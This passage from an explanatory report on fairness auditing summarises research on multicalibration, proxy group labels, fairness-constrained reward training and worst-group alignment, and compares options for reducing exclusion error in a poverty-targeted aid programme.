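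Results from industry are more favourable. Tax and colleagues built a version that needs a list of features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups. In live tests at Meta, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. The two sets of results are compatible because Meta has far more data than most public benchmarks contain. A poverty formula trained on a few thousand households is closer to the cases in which Hansen and colleagues found little benefit.

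*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applied the same tool to a language model judge, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Without being given a list of biases, the tool reduced the median error associated with an answer's position by about 64 percent, with its length by 60 percent, and with whether it came from the judge's own model family by 46 percent. Accuracy also rose by 4.6 points on average. Naming the biases reduced the errors further. The groups in this study are kinds of answer, not groups of people. According to the paper, the method's guarantees weaken for rare groups, and the method inherits faults in the human labels.

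### When the auditor must guess who belongs to a group

Auditors often don't know people's race or religion, because the law forbids using this information or an organization prefers not to ask for it. They may then guess it from names and addresses. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, note that a guess chosen to be right as often as possible can still bias the audit considerably.

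Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 1,000 poor households. A minority group makes up 60 percent of these households in the north and 20 percent in the south. One auditor labels every northern household as minority and every southern household as majority. Another counts each northern household as 0.6 of a minority household and each southern one as 0.2.

| Whom the programme misses | True gap in exclusion error | Gap with labels by district | Gap with fractions |
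|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the north and 50% of the south, in both groups | 8 points | 20 points | 8 points |
| 70% of the minority and 50% of the majority, in both districts | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

Fractions give the right answer if the errors depend only on where people live, but they miss most of the gap if the programme treats neighbours from the two groups differently.

Diana and colleagues propose training the guess of group membership so that its average matches the group's true share of the people the model gets wrong. In the second case, the minority makes up 68 percent of the missed households in the north, so the guesses for those households should average 68 percent instead of 60. This is easier than identifying each person's group correctly, but some organization must hold a sample with true group membership for the training.

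The arrangement helps protect privacy because the other organizations never see anyone's recorded race. A record of who belongs to a persecuted minority could do more harm than the errors it was meant to help find. A government could limit this risk by asking about ethnicity only in the audit sample and keeping the answers out of the registry that officials use to make payments.

### Fairness constraints in reward training

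If an audit finds a gap, a developer can try to remove it through training. Choi and colleagues add a penalty to reward training that grows for as long as the model's results for different groups are too far apart. They trained reward models on PRISM, then used them to choose answers on BBQ, the test of stereotypes. The table shows the results of training with the demographic parity constraint, for questions where the right answer is "unknown".

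| Language model | Bias score: original | Bias score: with constraint | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the constraint, so ordinary reward training may account for part of the improvement. The models are also small, and the experiments selected among answers without reinforcement learning.

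Choi and colleagues prove that training on a fair reward produces a model at least as fair as training on an ordinary reward would, apart from some slack. Halving the part of that slack that depends on the smallest group takes four times as many comparisons from that group. They also show that training can increase unfairness by at most √(2 × KL divergence). Even best-of-4 has a KL divergence of about 0.64, which gives a limit of 1.13. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this limit offers protection only when optimization is very light.

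Ouyang and colleagues added a different penalty, for rewards that are uneven across the training data. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 78.1 percent without the penalty, 78.4 percent with the first version of it, and 77.5 percent with the second. The second version also lowered accuracy on difficult conversations from 57.0 to 53.3 percent, a drop that is mostly hidden in the average. They also found that weighting the penalty too heavily made the trained model's answers worse. Their method mainly evens out rewards between types of data, so their results are weaker evidence about groups of people.

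### Training for the worst-served group

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids forcing the groups to share one set of preferences, but leaves less data for each model. *SharedRep-RLHF* tested Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which trains for the group with the lowest reward, by repeating their film-review experiment. The minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Most ethnic, religious or language minorities would supply much less. Letting the groups' reward models share features improved the win rate against the original method by up to 20 percent.

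The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible answers. This method might therefore prioritize people who are nearly indifferent over those with strong preferences that the model does not reflect.

Another approach gives different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures a group's loss by its distortion, which is the benefit the group would get from its best fixed choice divided by the benefit it actually gets. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under a method that treats everyone alike and 1.08 under the paper's method. The paper's method therefore gave that group about 93 percent of the benefit of its best fixed choice,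 compared with 78 percent under the other method.

Choosing answers according to each user's group can resolve real disagreements. If half of users benefit only from one answer and half only from another, any shared policy gives an average benefit of 0.5 out of 1, while a policy that uses each user's group can reach 1. The total number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so halving that share doubles the number. The loss of privacy is a greater drawback, because the system has to know each user's group whenever it answers. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing an answer, though Brodkey and colleagues also report lower distortion in every group for synthetic ratings of six written answers.

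### Better information, more places or larger payments

For an aid programme, the main alternatives to a better formula cost money. The table uses the normal model to apply some of them to the earlier example of equally poor town and herding households. Under the present quota, the formula explains 60 percent of the variation in consumption in town and 30 percent among herders.

| Option | Households paid | Town: exclusion error | Herders: exclusion error |
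|---|---|---|---|
| Present quota | 20% | 31% | 61% |
| Better questions, so the formula explains 60% in both groups | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| Fewer questions, so it explains 30% in both groups | 20% | 54% | 54% |
| Twice as many places | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| A quarter of the places by lottery | 20% | 37% | 67% |

Better questions reduce errors overall and make them equal between the groups, although poor town households lose some places to poor herders. Using a separate formula for each group would not do this, because the example already assumes the best formula for each.

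Asking fewer questions also makes the errors equal, so both changes would pass an audit that checked only for equality. But asking fewer questions raises the overall exclusion error from 46 to 54 percent. Poor herders still gain, because worse information about town households leaves more places for them. A language model has no places to reallocate, so making its answers worse for one group would help nobody.

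A repair can sometimes narrow the gap between groups without making any group worse off. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested a repair to a speech model on recordings of people with different accents. The error rate fell from 28.7 to 23.5 percent for the worst-served accent and from 16.1 to 14.9 percent for the best-served. The gap narrowed from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and no group did worse.

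Doubling the number of places helps both groups most and narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 19. But poor herders, who were twice as likely to miss out as poor town households, become nearly three times as likely. If the total budget stays the same, each payment would also be halved.

In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to compare surveying more households with paying more of them. They begin with a programme that has data on 20 percent of households and pays $100 to 5 percent of them. If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, paying one more household does much more good than surveying one more, but costs about eight times as much. The benefit per dollar is therefore about the same, and the programme should expand both together as its budget grows.

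The advice reverses if the government cares how poor each recipient is. With the same survey and prices, but with the strong weighting towards poorer households used in the Bangladesh comparison, much of the initial budget should go to collecting data.

With data coverage held at 20 percent, large payments to a few households do more good when the budget is small, and smaller payments to many households do more good when it is larger. Spending more to improve prediction is not always worthwhile. Among German jobseekers, records of past contact with the employment agency provided nearly all the useful information, and other administrative data added little.

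These calculations add up benefits over the whole population, so the best overall plan could still leave a small group out. If an audit finds that most herders are missing from the registry, a government could first calculate the cost of surveying them and then decide how to spend the rest of its budget. A general increase in data coverage might reach the towns first because visits there are cheaper.

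### Lotteries and appeals

The lottery in the table fills a quarter of the places from households the formula did not select. It raises exclusion error by about 6 points in both groups and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But it gives every household some chance of a payment. If the programme chooses recipients ten times, a poor household that the formula always rejects has about a 45 percent chance of at least one payment. If officials also measure the consumption of lottery winners, they learn about the households the formula rejects, including how many are poor.

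Appeals could correct individual mistakes without lowering accuracy for others if the programme has extra places for those who succeed. But they can widen the gap in exclusion error between groups. Suppose that every poor household that appeals wins a place, and that 40 percent of the missed households in town appeal but only 10 percent of the missed herders do. Exclusion error then falls from 31 to 19 percent in town and from 61 to 55 percent among herders, so the gap grows from 30 to 36 points. To avoid this, officials would have to look for missed households in the groups that rarely appeal.
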